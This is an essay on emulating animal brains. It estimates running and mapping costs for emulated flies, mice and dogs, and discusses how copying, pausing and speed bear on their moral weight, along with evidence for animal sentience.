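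Data movement gets harder as models spread over more chips. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. Although each neuron had only 600 synapses on average, the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. The GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. At $2 per GPU-hour, an hour of simulated life would have cost around $2 million to $3 million. Fudan's chips were older and would rent for less, but the cost would still be far enough above $40,000 to treat the formula as a lower bound. A brain model small enough to fit on one chip avoids this problem, so emulating an insect is cheaper than its neuron count alone would imply.

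The largest uncertainty is how much biology a model has to include. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in the 2024 fly model, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments, so that signals can differ between branches, multiplies the work by roughly the number of compartments. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, but some models use hundreds or thousands. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the mouse's neurons alone would need about 360 H100s, and the hourly price would exceed $700.

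The next level down is individual molecules. Simulations that follow single atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic at present to model even one neuron that way for a useful length of time. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Scaled down to a dog's brain and priced at today's rates, those estimates range from about 75 cents an hour to more than $700 trillion an hour.

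Even the moderately detailed model leaves out long-term learning, neuromodulators and the brain's non-neuronal cells. The post estimates that learning would double both the memory each synapse needs and the amount of arithmetic, so an emulated mouse that could remember its owner would cost perhaps two to four times as much as the $44 mouse. That is a modest increase for an ability a pet can hardly do without. Finding out what rules synapses follow when they change is harder, but this would add to the cost of research rather than the cost of running the emulation.

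For the smallest animals, B may exceed everything else. On the formula above, the worm's 302 neurons and 6,200 synapses need about 1.5 billion operations a second, which would cost around 40 cents a year. Simulating soil, bacteria and a soft body will almost certainly cost more. A fly also needs something to see. A current games console can perform around ten trillion operations a second and uses much of that capacity to draw its scenes. Updating every neuron and synapse in a fly by brute force takes less than half of that ten trillion.

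Collins expected the rest of an insect to need less computing than its nervous system, but his figure for the nervous system was inflated. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing a good enough body and world would take for an emulated animal. Many animals can share a world, though, so a thousand bees would need a thousand brains and bodies but only one simulated meadow. For insects, then, running cost probably depends more on how rich their world is than on how many neurons they have.

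### The cost of the first one

These estimates all assume that a working emulation already exists. To make the first one, someone has to map a brain, measure how its neurons behave and fit a model to the results. If that costs F, and all copies of the emulation together run for H hours, spreading the expense across them adds F/H to the running cost of each hour. For a mouse emulation that cost $1 billion to develop, this would add $1 an hour if a million households each ran it for a thousand hours, or $100 an hour if only a thousand laboratories each ran it for ten thousand hours.

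Mapping is the step with the best record of past costs. The original worm connectome cost about $5 million in today's money, or $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on flies and larval fish cost about $100 per neuron, which comes to $14 million for a fly. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a computer's tracing of one fly neuron, but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is longer and more branched. Proofreading alone therefore costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron, and at that price a mouse connectome would cost $70 billion.

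In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a lower estimate, which Schons summarises. Imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Schons now thinks that five years and $100 million might be enough, because of three advances. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring cells easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Dividing Wellcome's figure for proofreading by 80 leaves $90 million to $260 million, excluding imaging. Later in the essay,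 Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one tens of millions. Those figures look easier to defend.

Modellers also need the rules of learning, which a connectome doesn't supply. Watching a synapse change over several days would require imaging it repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods with enough resolution to show its structure destroy the tissue. One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and examine each batch at a different time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but leaves open how many would be enough. The rules of learning are probably much the same from one brain to another, so researchers might need to pay for the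 measurements only once, or once per species.

Zanichelli and colleagues did not estimate the computing needed to fit a model to data, because it varies too much from project to project. Schons guesses that a convincing emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million in total, and a first mouse about $1 billion. He says the mouse figure could easily be ten times too low.

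### When a household could afford one

Running an emulated pet for just under three hours a day adds up to about a thousand hours a year. At $1 an hour, a household would spend $1,000 a year, which many families already spend on a living dog, so $1 an hour is a reasonable threshold for "affordable". The table below estimates when each animal's running cost might fall to that level.

The lower costs assume an event-driven program and 8 bytes per synapse, while the higher costs assume 32 bytes, which leaves room for learning. Both also assume that finches, cats and dogs have as many synapses per neuron as mice, and that bees and zebrafish larvae have as many as flies, though these ratios are guesses. The costs exclude bodies, surroundings and development.

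The dates also depend on how fast hardware gets cheaper. Between 2004 and 2024, the memory of leading supercomputers grew about 540-fold, doubling roughly every two years. The speed of connections between chips has doubled about every four years. The earlier dates are based on the assumption that the cost of running an emulation halves every two years from 2026, and the later dates on the assumption that it halves every four. Both rates come from trends in memory and connection speed rather than price, so applying them to cost is a further assumption.

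| Animal | Running cost per hour today | Running cost reaches $1 | A convincing emulation might exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | 1–4 cents | already below | 2029–2034 |
| Honeybee | 10–30 cents | already below | by the mid-2030s |
| Mouse | $44–$180 | 2037–2056 | 2030s or 2040s |
| Zebra finch | $80–$310 | 2039–2059 | probably after the mouse |
| Cat | $720–$2,900 | 2045–2072 | between mouse and human |
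| Dog | $1,300–$5,300 | 2047–2075 | between mouse and human |

The estimates in the last column for the fly and zebrafish come from Schons and a May 2026 article by the Allen Institute, both of which give three to eight years. The two sources are not independent, because the article reports on the project that Schons led. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* includes bees among the animals that researchers might emulate within the decade. Schons gives the 2030s for the first emulated mouse and the late 2040s for the first emulated human. He calls these dates optimistic and says that the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. All these forecasts depend on funding that nobody has yet promised.

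Every tenfold error in the estimated running cost moves the date when an emulation becomes affordable by 7 to 13 years. If a dog needs a hundred times more computing than the table assumes, the earliest date moves from 2047 to about 2060 and the latest to the start of the next century. Running the dog day and night on the same $1,000 a year would require a price of about 11 cents an hour, which adds another 6 to 13 years. Better algorithms could bring the dates forward. According to the post, for instance, modellers might save a good deal of memory by deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses, although nobody has tested how that affects a detailed brain model.

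### What comes last

A household could pay today for the computing to run an emulated insect or fish larva, but no such emulation exists. The project's digest names experimental data as the main barrier for the whole field, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

For mammals, it is harder to predict whether the emulation or an affordable price will come first. Laboratories could already afford to run a mouse at $44 to $180 an hour, so for them too the price will be affordable before the emulation exists. For households, a mouse emulation might exist for ten years or more before it became cheap enough to keep, or the price might fall long before anyone had built one. It seems somewhat more likely that the price will fall first, because modellers may never get the data in the form they want. Schons expects that recording a whole mouse brain, neuron by neuron, may not be possible until late this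 century, if ever.

Without such recordings, a mouse emulation would have to predict what neurons do from how they look and which molecules they contain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite some evidence that this can work, from a study of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. But a prediction that works for single synapses in a slice of tissue might still fail for seventy million neurons acting together. If it does fail, falling prices won't solve the problem, and the estimated dates for emulating cats and dogs will mean little.

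### Cheaper imitations

An emulated pet would also have to compete with scripted animals. A games console or a phone can already run a dog that fetches, sulks and wags its tail, at almost no extra cost. Language models can make such an animal more responsive. The LessWrong post quotes prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens (the chunks of text such models produce). At those prices, a model that issued a ten-token command every five seconds would cost roughly 7 to 22 cents an hour for its output. That is hundreds of times cheaper than an emulated mouse at today's prices, and thousands of times cheaper than an emulated dog.

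The post estimates that an emulated human knowledge worker would cost 40 to 200 times as much per hour as a living one, and that purpose-built AI would be far cheaper than either. It concludes that emulations will be worth their price only to buyers who specifically need a human. The same is probably true of emulated pets. Someone who wants company while watching television needs something that acts like a dog, and most of what a dog's brain computes doesn't affect how it behaves on the sofa.

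Emulations might also improve the imitations. A company could run an emulated dog for a while, record what it does and train a small neural network to do the same, which is called distillation. The post's author guesses that copying the next few seconds of behaviour this way would be fairly cheap, but is much less confident about copying how an individual changes over months or years. A distilled dog might greet its owner convincingly but never get to know her. The training could also require the original emulation to live through years of its own time, so a shop full of imitation dogs might depend on a few real emulations.

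The buyers would include laboratories, bereaved owners, and people willing to pay extra for a pet that might really be fond of them. Bereaved owners would be the hardest to supply. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals and to resemble no particular one, so a family whose dog had died would need a scan of its own dog's brain and would have to pay the full cost itself. Even if mapping fell to about one cent per neuron, which would put a human connectome within reach of a billion-dollar project, mapping the dog's brain would cost $22 million.

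## How pausing, copying and speed affect how many there are

That $22 million would pay for one scan. Once the family has it, a second dog needs no further mapping. When owners can pause and copy their dogs, the question "How many emulated dogs are there?" has at least four answers:

1. Stored snapshots: saved states from which somebody could start or resume a dog.
2. Distinct individuals: dogs with different pasts, whether they are running or stopped.
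3. Running instances: dogs that are running at this moment.
4. Total subjective time: the hours that all the dogs together have lived, as measured by their own brain activity.

Counting snapshots, individuals or hours of life can give very different totals. Suppose someone runs an emulated mouse for an hour every evening and saves it every five minutes, the interval Hanson expected for emulated people. After a year there are 4,380 snapshots, one individual and 365 hours of life, and no mouse is running for 23 hours of every day.

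Someone worried about suffering needs to know the total subjective time, which is N × h in the formula for expected moral size. Someone who thinks ending an animal's life is a further wrong also needs to know the number of individuals. The number running at any moment mostly determines the hardware cost. A snapshot stored on a disk probably has no experiences, because nothing is happening in it.

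### Taking turns on the same hardware

Suppose a company rents enough hardware to run 1,000 emulated dogs at once at their natural speed. If the dogs run continuously, the company can serve 1,000 owners, and the dogs live a total of 24,000 hours a day. If each owner wants a dog for only one hour a day, 24 dogs can take turns on the hardware for one, so the company can have 24,000 dogs, but the total is still 24,000 hours a day.

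| How the company uses its hardware | Snapshots, if it keeps one per dog | Distinct dogs | Running at once | Dog-hours lived per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dog runs day and night | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Every dog runs one hour a day, spread evenly | 24,000 | 24,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Every dog runs one hour a day, between 6 and 10 p.m. | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 in the evening, otherwise none | 4,000 |
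| Every dog runs at ten times natural speed, day and night | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24,000 |

At most twenty-four dogs can share the hardware this way, and a real company would probably manage fewer because most owners will want their dogs after work. If all of them want an hour between six and ten in the evening, only four dogs can take turns, and the hardware sits idle for the other twenty hours unless the company finds customers in other time zones. Swapping dogs should not be much of an obstacle, since each GPU loads only its own share of the dog, at most 80 gigabytes, which takes eight seconds at ten gigabytes a second.

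With a fixed amount of hardware, running dogs in turns increases their number but not their total subjective time. It can increase that time indirectly by making a dog cheaper to own. At $1 an hour, a dog that runs constantly costs $8,760 a year, and one that runs for an hour a day costs $365. If 1,000 households would pay the higher price, total subjective time rises only if more than 24,000 would pay the lower one. With 100,000 customers, the dogs would live about four times as many hours in total as before, and with 10,000, fewer than half as many. A rise seems more likely than a fall, because few households would spend $8,760 a year on a pet and many could spend $365, but there is no market yet to test this.

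A dog whose emulation runs for an hour a day also ages slowly. It lives about fifteen days in a calendar year, so a twelve-year life would take 288 years. A million emulated dogs counted in a future census might therefore live only as much in a year as about 42,000 dogs emulated continuously.

### Speed and the price of memory

If cost rises in proportion to speed, running an emulation faster gives it more life per day but no more per dollar. A dog run at ten times its natural speed lives 240 hours in a day but needs ten times the hardware, so each hour costs the same as before.

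Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed from at least a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster. The relationship fails for very slow emulations because of the cost of memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explained Hanson's reasoning with two emulated people. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing but about the same memory, because a brain has the same amount to store at any speed. Halving an emulation's speed therefore nearly halves its cost while computing is the main expense, but saves almost nothing once memory is. Hanson concluded that the slowest emulations would run at roughly the speed where computing and memory cost the same.

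He used estimates of the brain's computing and memory to put that speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. Grace remarked that at these rates "immortality looks a lot like dying". An emulation running at the middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year. A dog at that speed would live through three milliseconds in a calendar year, so its owner could hardly tell it from a snapshot.

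The estimates are very different for an emulated mouse. An event-driven mouse would need 22 GPUs to hold its synapses but only about four for arithmetic, so running it at half speed would cost almost as much as running it at natural speed. Running it faster would cost nothing extra until the arithmetic also needed 22 GPUs, at about five and a half times natural speed. At that speed, an hour of the mouse's life would cost $8 instead of $44, and a two-year life would cost about $140,000 instead of $770,000.

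That saving is still theoretical, because running a mouse faster would leave its chips less time to exchange messages. If engineers solved that problem, a laboratory could buy more than five times as much mouse life with the same money by running its mice fast. Speeding up a fly would save little, because its memory and arithmetic already need about the same share of a chip. Pet owners would save little too, because an emulated dog has to run at natural speed to play with a human.

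Because GPU memory is expensive, an owner who wanted a very slow mouse could store its synapses on disks instead. If disk space costs $20 per terabyte per month, the mouse's 1.8 terabytes would cost $36 a month, or about five cents an hour. A month of storage would cost less than running the mouse for one hour at natural speed. At about 1/160 of natural speed, the arithmetic would also cost five cents an hour, provided the disks could supply the data quickly enough. Below that speed, storage would cost more than arithmetic, and the owner might as well stop the mouse. This limit is still thousands of times faster than the top of Hanson's range, so it depends heavily on how much computing a brain needs for each byte it stores.

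Even with cheap storage, keeping all 4,380 of the mouse's snapshots in full would cost nearly $160,000 a month by the end of the first year. Its owner would more likely keep a few, or save only what had changed since the previous snapshot.

### Clock time and felt time

Suppose a laboratory runs an emulated mouse at a hundred times natural speed, and the mouse is in pain for one minute of clock time. Its modelled brain goes through everything a living mouse's brain would in a hundred minutes of pain, so if we count subjective time, we count a hundred minutes. Jason Schukraft defended a similar way of counting for living animals in a 2020 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He argued that an animal with a faster rate of experience has more subjective moments of pain during a painful event of a given length. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ in their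 rate of experience in a morally relevant way.

Some of the evidence comes from how fast a light must flicker before an animal sees it as steady. The threshold is about 60 flickers a second for humans, 146 for pied flycatchers, and somewhere between 200 and 350 for flies and honeybees. If animals with higher thresholds also experience more moments per second, an emulated fly would experience more moments per second than an emulated mouse, even if both ran at natural speed.

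In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) doubts that felt time matters in itself. Someone who has a pain for six minutes but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, something about the experience has to change, and he examines two theories of what that might be.

According to one theory, how long an experience feels depends on how fast we think. People in car accidents often report that everything slowed down, perhaps because their thoughts sped up and the car seemed slow by comparison. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the thoughts that accompany it are faster.

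The other theory holds that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. Mogensen objects that a mind without frames seems possible, and that counting frames would give absurd results for it. If an unbroken stretch of experience counted as one frame, eight hours of continuous pain would be no worse than one second. He accepts that extra frames might make a pain worse if each were a short burst of pain followed by a gap of unconsciousness, since more bursts would fill more of the time with pain. But then how bad the pain is depends on clock time. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. With bursts of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 30, a faster frame rate could make the pain at most four times as bad.

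Mogensen discusses what seems to be a simple argument against his view, based on emulations. In it, tiny probes record everything in a woman's nervous system throughout her life, and people later run a simulation from the recordings twice, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Both runs go through the same steps, and the simulated woman could never tell which run she was in. Many people conclude that both lives contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

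Mogensen replies that two pains can be indistinguishable to the minds that have them without being equally bad. Suppose one mind with almost no memory has a perfectly steady pain for one second, and another such mind has the same pain for two. Each instant t of the shorter pain can be paired with the instant 2t of the longer one, and the paired instants feel the same. Yet the longer pain is surely worse. He also rejects the argument that speed cannot matter because computation is only a sequence of steps. He says that abstract models of computation are incomplete because they leave out time, and minds exist in time.

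Readers of Mogensen's online summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, challenged him on this. One pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't slow the signals inside it but only lengthens the wait between steps, which seems no more important than a period of unconsciousness. A commenter on another forum page, *Welfare and felt duration*, imagined two identical brains, rather than computers, that undergo the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other.

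The point about waiting becomes stronger when emulations take turns. Suppose one set of chips runs two mice, switching between them every thousandth of a second. Each mouse takes two minutes to get through one minute of its life, but it is stopped for half of that time. If an emulated dog experiences nothing while its owner has it switched off overnight, the mouse experiences nothing during its pauses either, so sharing the chips cannot double its pain. Mogensen could accept this, since he can leave pauses out of the clock time he counts. But he would still have to say that moving the mouse to chips that complete each step in half the time would halve its pain, which is much harder to believe.

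His view also has strange consequences for very slow emulations. At Hanson's middle speed, one subjective second of pain would last 317 years of clock time. If clock time is the right measure and most of those years are not pauses, a mouse that felt that one second of pain would be far worse off than one that suffered for a whole day at natural speed.

Mogensen is not certain. He gave 10–30% where Schukraft gave 70%, and said that his figures were neither stable nor especially well considered. Those figures concern differences between living species, but suppose we apply them to the mouse at a hundred times natural speed. A 10% chance that a hundred minutes count and a 90% chance that only one does gives an average of about 11 minutes, and raising the 10% to 30% gives about 31. So even a sceptic should count the mouse's pain as more than one minute's worth.

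### When a second run is identical

Adding up subjective time also assumes that every instance counts separately. A thousand mice that each live a different hour have clearly lived a thousand hours, but it is less clear how to count the hours if all of them live exactly the same one.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He called the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification. He set aside the separate question of whether there are two persons.

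Bostrom defended Duplication mainly by pointing to the consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to the copying. Torturing someone would also be less bad if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. In an infinite universe, where chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could cause a new pain. He thought it absurd that a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 p.m., on entering a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

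Unification would also undermine science in an infinite universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 because their equipment is faulty, but far more will get the right answer, which is why the measurement is evidence. If identical experiences merged into one, the right and wrong readings would be equally common.

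On a mailing list in 2008, a contributor named Bruno called the argument about causing pain in an infinite universe "wishful thinking". He replied that even if every experience occurs somewhere, some histories are rarer than others, and ethics could be about how common they are. This reply leaves room for ethics, but only by making the number of occurrences matter, which is most of what Bostrom argued for. The case of copying a brain in pain doesn't depend on the universe being infinite.

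Bostrom then asked when one experience becomes two. He imagined a computer made of copper wires that runs both a mind and its virtual world. Someone splits every component lengthwise, puts insulation between the halves and then moves them apart, so that two computers run the same program. Bostrom concluded that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to a different input on its own. Just imagining a dividing line through the wires changes nothing, and moving the halves apart changes little once they are insulated.

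The insulation can be added to one part of the computer at a time. Duplicating single components whose signals merge again immediately doesn't create a second experience, because one logic gate is far too simple to have one. If a large enough part of the computer runs separately for long enough, part of the experience occurs twice. This could matter for emulated animals because some safety-critical computers run the same calculation on two processors and compare the results to catch errors. An emulation run this way would have two streams of experience if each processor ran the whole brain separately. If the processors compared results after every tiny step and passed on a single answer, it would probably have one.

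Bostrom considered a computer with unreliable parts. Suppose that each logic gate gives the right output with 99% probability, and that by luck every gate is right throughout a run, so the computer goes through the right states. If the gates become gradually less reliable until their outputs are pure noise, at some point no mind is running, even if the outputs happen to be right. Bostrom found it implausible that experience would vanish suddenly at a particular level of reliability. He suggested that the quantity of experience declines smoothly, so that a system might have 0.85 of a pain. The pain would feel the same to the system, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one mouse is in pain than when two are.

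Ordinary chips are so reliable that the discount for noise would be negligible. A company that ran cheap pets on noisy, low-power chips might be more tempted to apply it. But noise also affects living neurons, so unless that noise is part of what the brain is supposed to do, the same reasoning might imply that a living mouse has less than one mouse's worth of pain.

### Whether replicas carry full weight

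Even if Duplication is right and there are a thousand experiences, they might not matter a thousand times as much as one. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagined a terminally ill woman, Alice, whose brain can be scanned and emulated. People could give N different patients one good emulated life each, or give Alice the same good life N times. Nobody outside would observe these lives, and no copy of Alice would know about the others. Replaying Alice's life would be cheaper because it takes only one scan.

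Kent saw no good reason to care whether the lives run one after another or all at once, as long as all of them are certain to happen. He took two intuitions about repetition more seriously. "Replication futility" is the view that running Alice N times is no better than running her once. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that running Alice N times is less good than running N different people. Kent found it hard to shake the feeling that creating a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than creating one with a billion different people. It might also be unfair to give Alice every life when others could have had one. He read Derek Parfit, a philosopher known for thought experiments about replicas, as leaning towards futility, because Parfit thought that being replaced by two replicas was only about as good as ordinary survival.

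Someone could argue that repeating a life adds nothing of value because the repeats are not separate experiences. Kent observed that it is hard to say how many times one computer runs a program, since someone could mentally split each wire in two and count two runs. Under Bostrom's insulation test there is only one run, because the halves of an ordinary wire cannot act independently. Someone could also accept that the experiences are separate and still hold that repeating them adds nothing of value.

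Suppose a laboratory starts 1,000 mice from one snapshot. The runs are identical because each mouse gets the same painful stimulus for an hour and the same random numbers. On Duplication, with every hour at full weight, the laboratory has caused 1,000 hours of pain, while on Unification it has caused one. Replication futility, applied to pain, also counts only one hour, even if a thousand separate experiences occurred. Replication inferiority gives a total in between, depending on the discount. If each further mouse counted nine-tenths as much as the one before, the 1,000 hours would count as ten.

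Kent's reasons seem much weaker for mice in pain than for Alice. Variety may be part of what makes a universe good, so a billion identical Alices may make a dull one. But pain is bad for the mouse that has it, and another mouse in the same pain does nothing to relieve it. Fairness doesn't favour a discount either, because giving one individual all the bad lives is hardly fairer than giving it all the good ones. For suffering, at least, counting every run in full seems more defensible.

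A laboratory would rarely have a reason to run identical mice, since the second run would give it no new information. Apart from error checking, identical runs would mostly occur when someone replayed a recorded session exactly. More often, copies will start out identical and then diverge. For example, the thousand mice might be identical for one second, and then each might see a slightly different flicker of light. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) discusses a man and his replica who differ only in that one sees a 0 and the other a 1 in the same experiment, and predicts that even this will have some subtle effect on their later moods and behaviour.

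On Unification, the mice share one experience for the first second, until their experiences diverge. Over the hour, that comes to 3,599,001 seconds of pain, compared with 3,600,000 under Duplication, a difference of less than 0.03%. So when copies soon diverge, the choice between Duplication and Unification makes little difference to the total amount of suffering.

Kent's intuitions about identical copies are hard to set aside because he argued that they also apply to nearly identical ones. If one copy of Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, her life surely doesn't go from adding no value to adding as much as a stranger's. Lives that are similar enough should therefore get nearly the same discount as identical ones. Kent tried to express this by making the value of a group of lives depend partly on the distance between them, d(L, L′), but he offered no way to measure that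 distance. A thousand mice spending an hour in identical virtual cages might remain close together by any such measure, even though no two had quite the same experience.

Because copying a snapshot is much cheaper than mapping another brain, most emulated mice would probably come from a few scans. Anyone who accepted Kent's discount could then give less moral weight to nearly all of them.

The same discount might apply to living animals. Kent asked whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's, and asked the same about cows, sheep and flatworms. He urged caution about applying this idea to people, because a measure of how similar human lives are could be used to dehumanise some group. He suggested that any sensible measure might treat every two human lives as infinitely different, but did not suggest the same for animals.

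Laboratories already breed living mice to be genetically almost identical and keep them in matching cages. If the pain of a thousand emulated mice matters less because they are nearly identical, the pain of a thousand of these laboratory mice should matter less too. People who think each living mouse's pain counts in full have to reject this reasoning for emulated mice as well, or find some other difference between them.

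### Backups and the loss of a mind

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) suggested that living brains, unlike emulations, may be impossible to copy perfectly. Quantum mechanics forbids a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so if microscopic quantum details affect what a brain does, nobody could duplicate it exactly without disturbing the original. Aaronson presented this as a possibility that science might test, and was sceptical of it himself.

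Aaronson raised the obvious moral objection to his own idea, that giving emulated people less protection because they lack some special physical ingredient would be a "meatist" double standard. He answered by basing protection on irreplaceability. He opposed any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner", and thought it was worse when they were more valuable and harder to replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulated person would then be like murder, while deleting one of several copies would be at worst like damaging property, because somebody could restore it from a backup. Aaronson saw a great advantage in being able to apply this rule without knowing whether emulations are conscious.

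His standard fits emulated people better than emulated animals. Most of the harm he describes falls on a society that loses a unique store of knowledge and experience, and society would lose little if one mouse's memories of a maze were destroyed. But the first mouse emulation would be so expensive to replace that destroying its only snapshot would be a grave matter by his standard, even if the mouse had never felt anything. The exception for owners is also awkward for pets, because an emulated person presumably owns their own thoughts, while an emulated dog's legal owner is somebody else.

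Backups are rarely complete. If an owner deletes an emulated dog at nine in the evening and restores it from a snapshot made that morning, the restored dog keeps nothing from the hours in between. Under Aaronson's rule, a deletion should be more serious the further the dog has diverged from its latest snapshot, so saving it every five minutes would make almost any deletion trivial.

An owner also could not raise an emulated mouse's standing by making it unpredictable. Aaronson considered an AI that breaks ties between its options using the movements of a gerbil in a box, which nobody can fully predict. It would be absurd if plugging in the gerbil gave the AI a freedom it had lacked. He answered that anyone could unplug the gerbil without changing the program, whereas the unpredictable part of a living brain might be inseparable from its thinking.

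Bostrom's case of copying a brain in pain shows that Aaronson's rule leaves out suffering. If the laboratory keeps the original snapshot and a record of the experiment, it can delete all 1,000 identical mice at the end of the hour without destroying anything it could not recreate. Under Aaronson's rule, there would be almost nothing wrong with the deletion. But the rule doesn't cover any pain the mice felt during that hour, and a backup doesn't make that pain hurt less.

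## Whether an emulated animal could feel anything

None of this counting matters if the mice feel nothing. The usual argument that they would feel something goes from the living animal to the copy:

1. The living animal is sentient.
2. Its sentience depends only on how its nervous system is organised, down to some level of detail.
3. The emulation reproduces that organisation down to that level.
4. So the emulation is sentient.

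The argument fails without the "only" in the second premise. Someone who thinks a dog's pain depends on its brain being alive, as well as on how the brain is organised, can accept everything else and still reject the conclusion. The argument also depends on how much detail counts as organisation. The second premise is easy to believe if organisation includes what every molecule does, but then no computer could satisfy the third. If it includes only the wiring, today's fly models come fairly close to satisfying the third premise, but the second becomes a bold claim.

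### Which living animals are sentient

For a mouse or a dog, the first premise is about as certain as any claim in this subject. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch says he has met very few people who can keep doubting that all mammals are sentient. The doubters he cites link consciousness to a part of the frontal cortex that is best developed in primates.

Birds are a harder case, because their ancestors split from those of mammals at least 170 million years ago and their brains have a different layout. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal with their heads whether they had seen something, then showed them a bright stimulus, a dim one or nothing. The crows sometimes gave the wrong answer when the stimulus was dim. Activity in a brain region that birds use for complex thinking matched what the crows reported, even when the report was wrong.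 Neuroscientists look for the same pattern in people to find the brain activity behind conscious sight.

In April 2024, a group of biologists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It claims "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) described this as a new consensus. A critic in The Transmitter called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research, though 480 researchers had signed it by then.

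Whether fish can feel depends largely on which theory of consciousness is right. Trout injected with an irritant under the skin rub the spot against gravel and the sides of the tank, and zebrafish keep inspecting new objects without any reward. But fish lack the layered cortex that mammals have. They probably feel nothing if feeling requires one, but they probably do feel if the older structures of the midbrain are enough for simple feelings. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch said he gives no current theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being right, and that scientists have too often dismissed the midbrain theories.

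The best-known argument about insects also comes from those theories. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein published it in 2016, and *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes it. They began with the neuroscientist Björn Merker's claim that a vertebrate's midbrain can support experience without a cortex. Part of the midbrain combines information from the senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings and uses it to direct movement. Barron and Klein argued that a structure in the insect brain called the central complex does the same job, so insects probably have experiences too.

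Merker's starting point, that experience doesn't require a cortex, relied on rats that still moved about purposefully after losing theirs and on children born without most of theirs. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* responds that there is strong evidence that people need a cortex for experience, and that Merker's evidence from rats concerned motor behaviour. *Insect Consciousness* suggests another objection. A robot can also hold information about its surroundings and use it to find its way, so a brain structure that does this need not produce experience.

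Collins describes circuit models, based on the anatomy of the central complex, that steer simulated insects through a virtual landscape and might explain how real insects take new shortcuts between remembered feeding sites. If Barron and Klein are right about insects, and the second premise holds at the level of circuits, programs like these may already have part of what an insect needs to feel. Most people will find that hard to believe and will want to reject one of the two claims. Barron and Klein could reply that the models do only a small part of what a real central complex does.

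Experiments on insect pain don't depend on any theory of the midbrain. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that insects never tend their injuries, which sceptics had long used to argue that insects feel no pain. Of 82 bees, 30 had one antenna touched with a soldering iron heated to 65°C, 28 were touched with an unheated iron, and 24 were left alone. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot iron groomed that antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other for 0.8. With the unheated iron, the averages were 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Over the full 25 minutes, however, bees groomed a touched antenna more than an untouched one whether or not the iron had been hot, so the evidence for a response to pain comes from the first two minutes.

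Gibbons and colleagues pointed out that this targeted grooming needs a brain, because nerves from the antenna run directly into it. That rules out a simple reflex in the nerve cord, but a brain circuit can also be simple. The 2024 model of the fly brain has no memory or moods, yet it contains a working circuit for grooming the antennae. Nobody has tested whether the model would respond differently to a hot iron, but targeted grooming by itself is weak evidence of pain.

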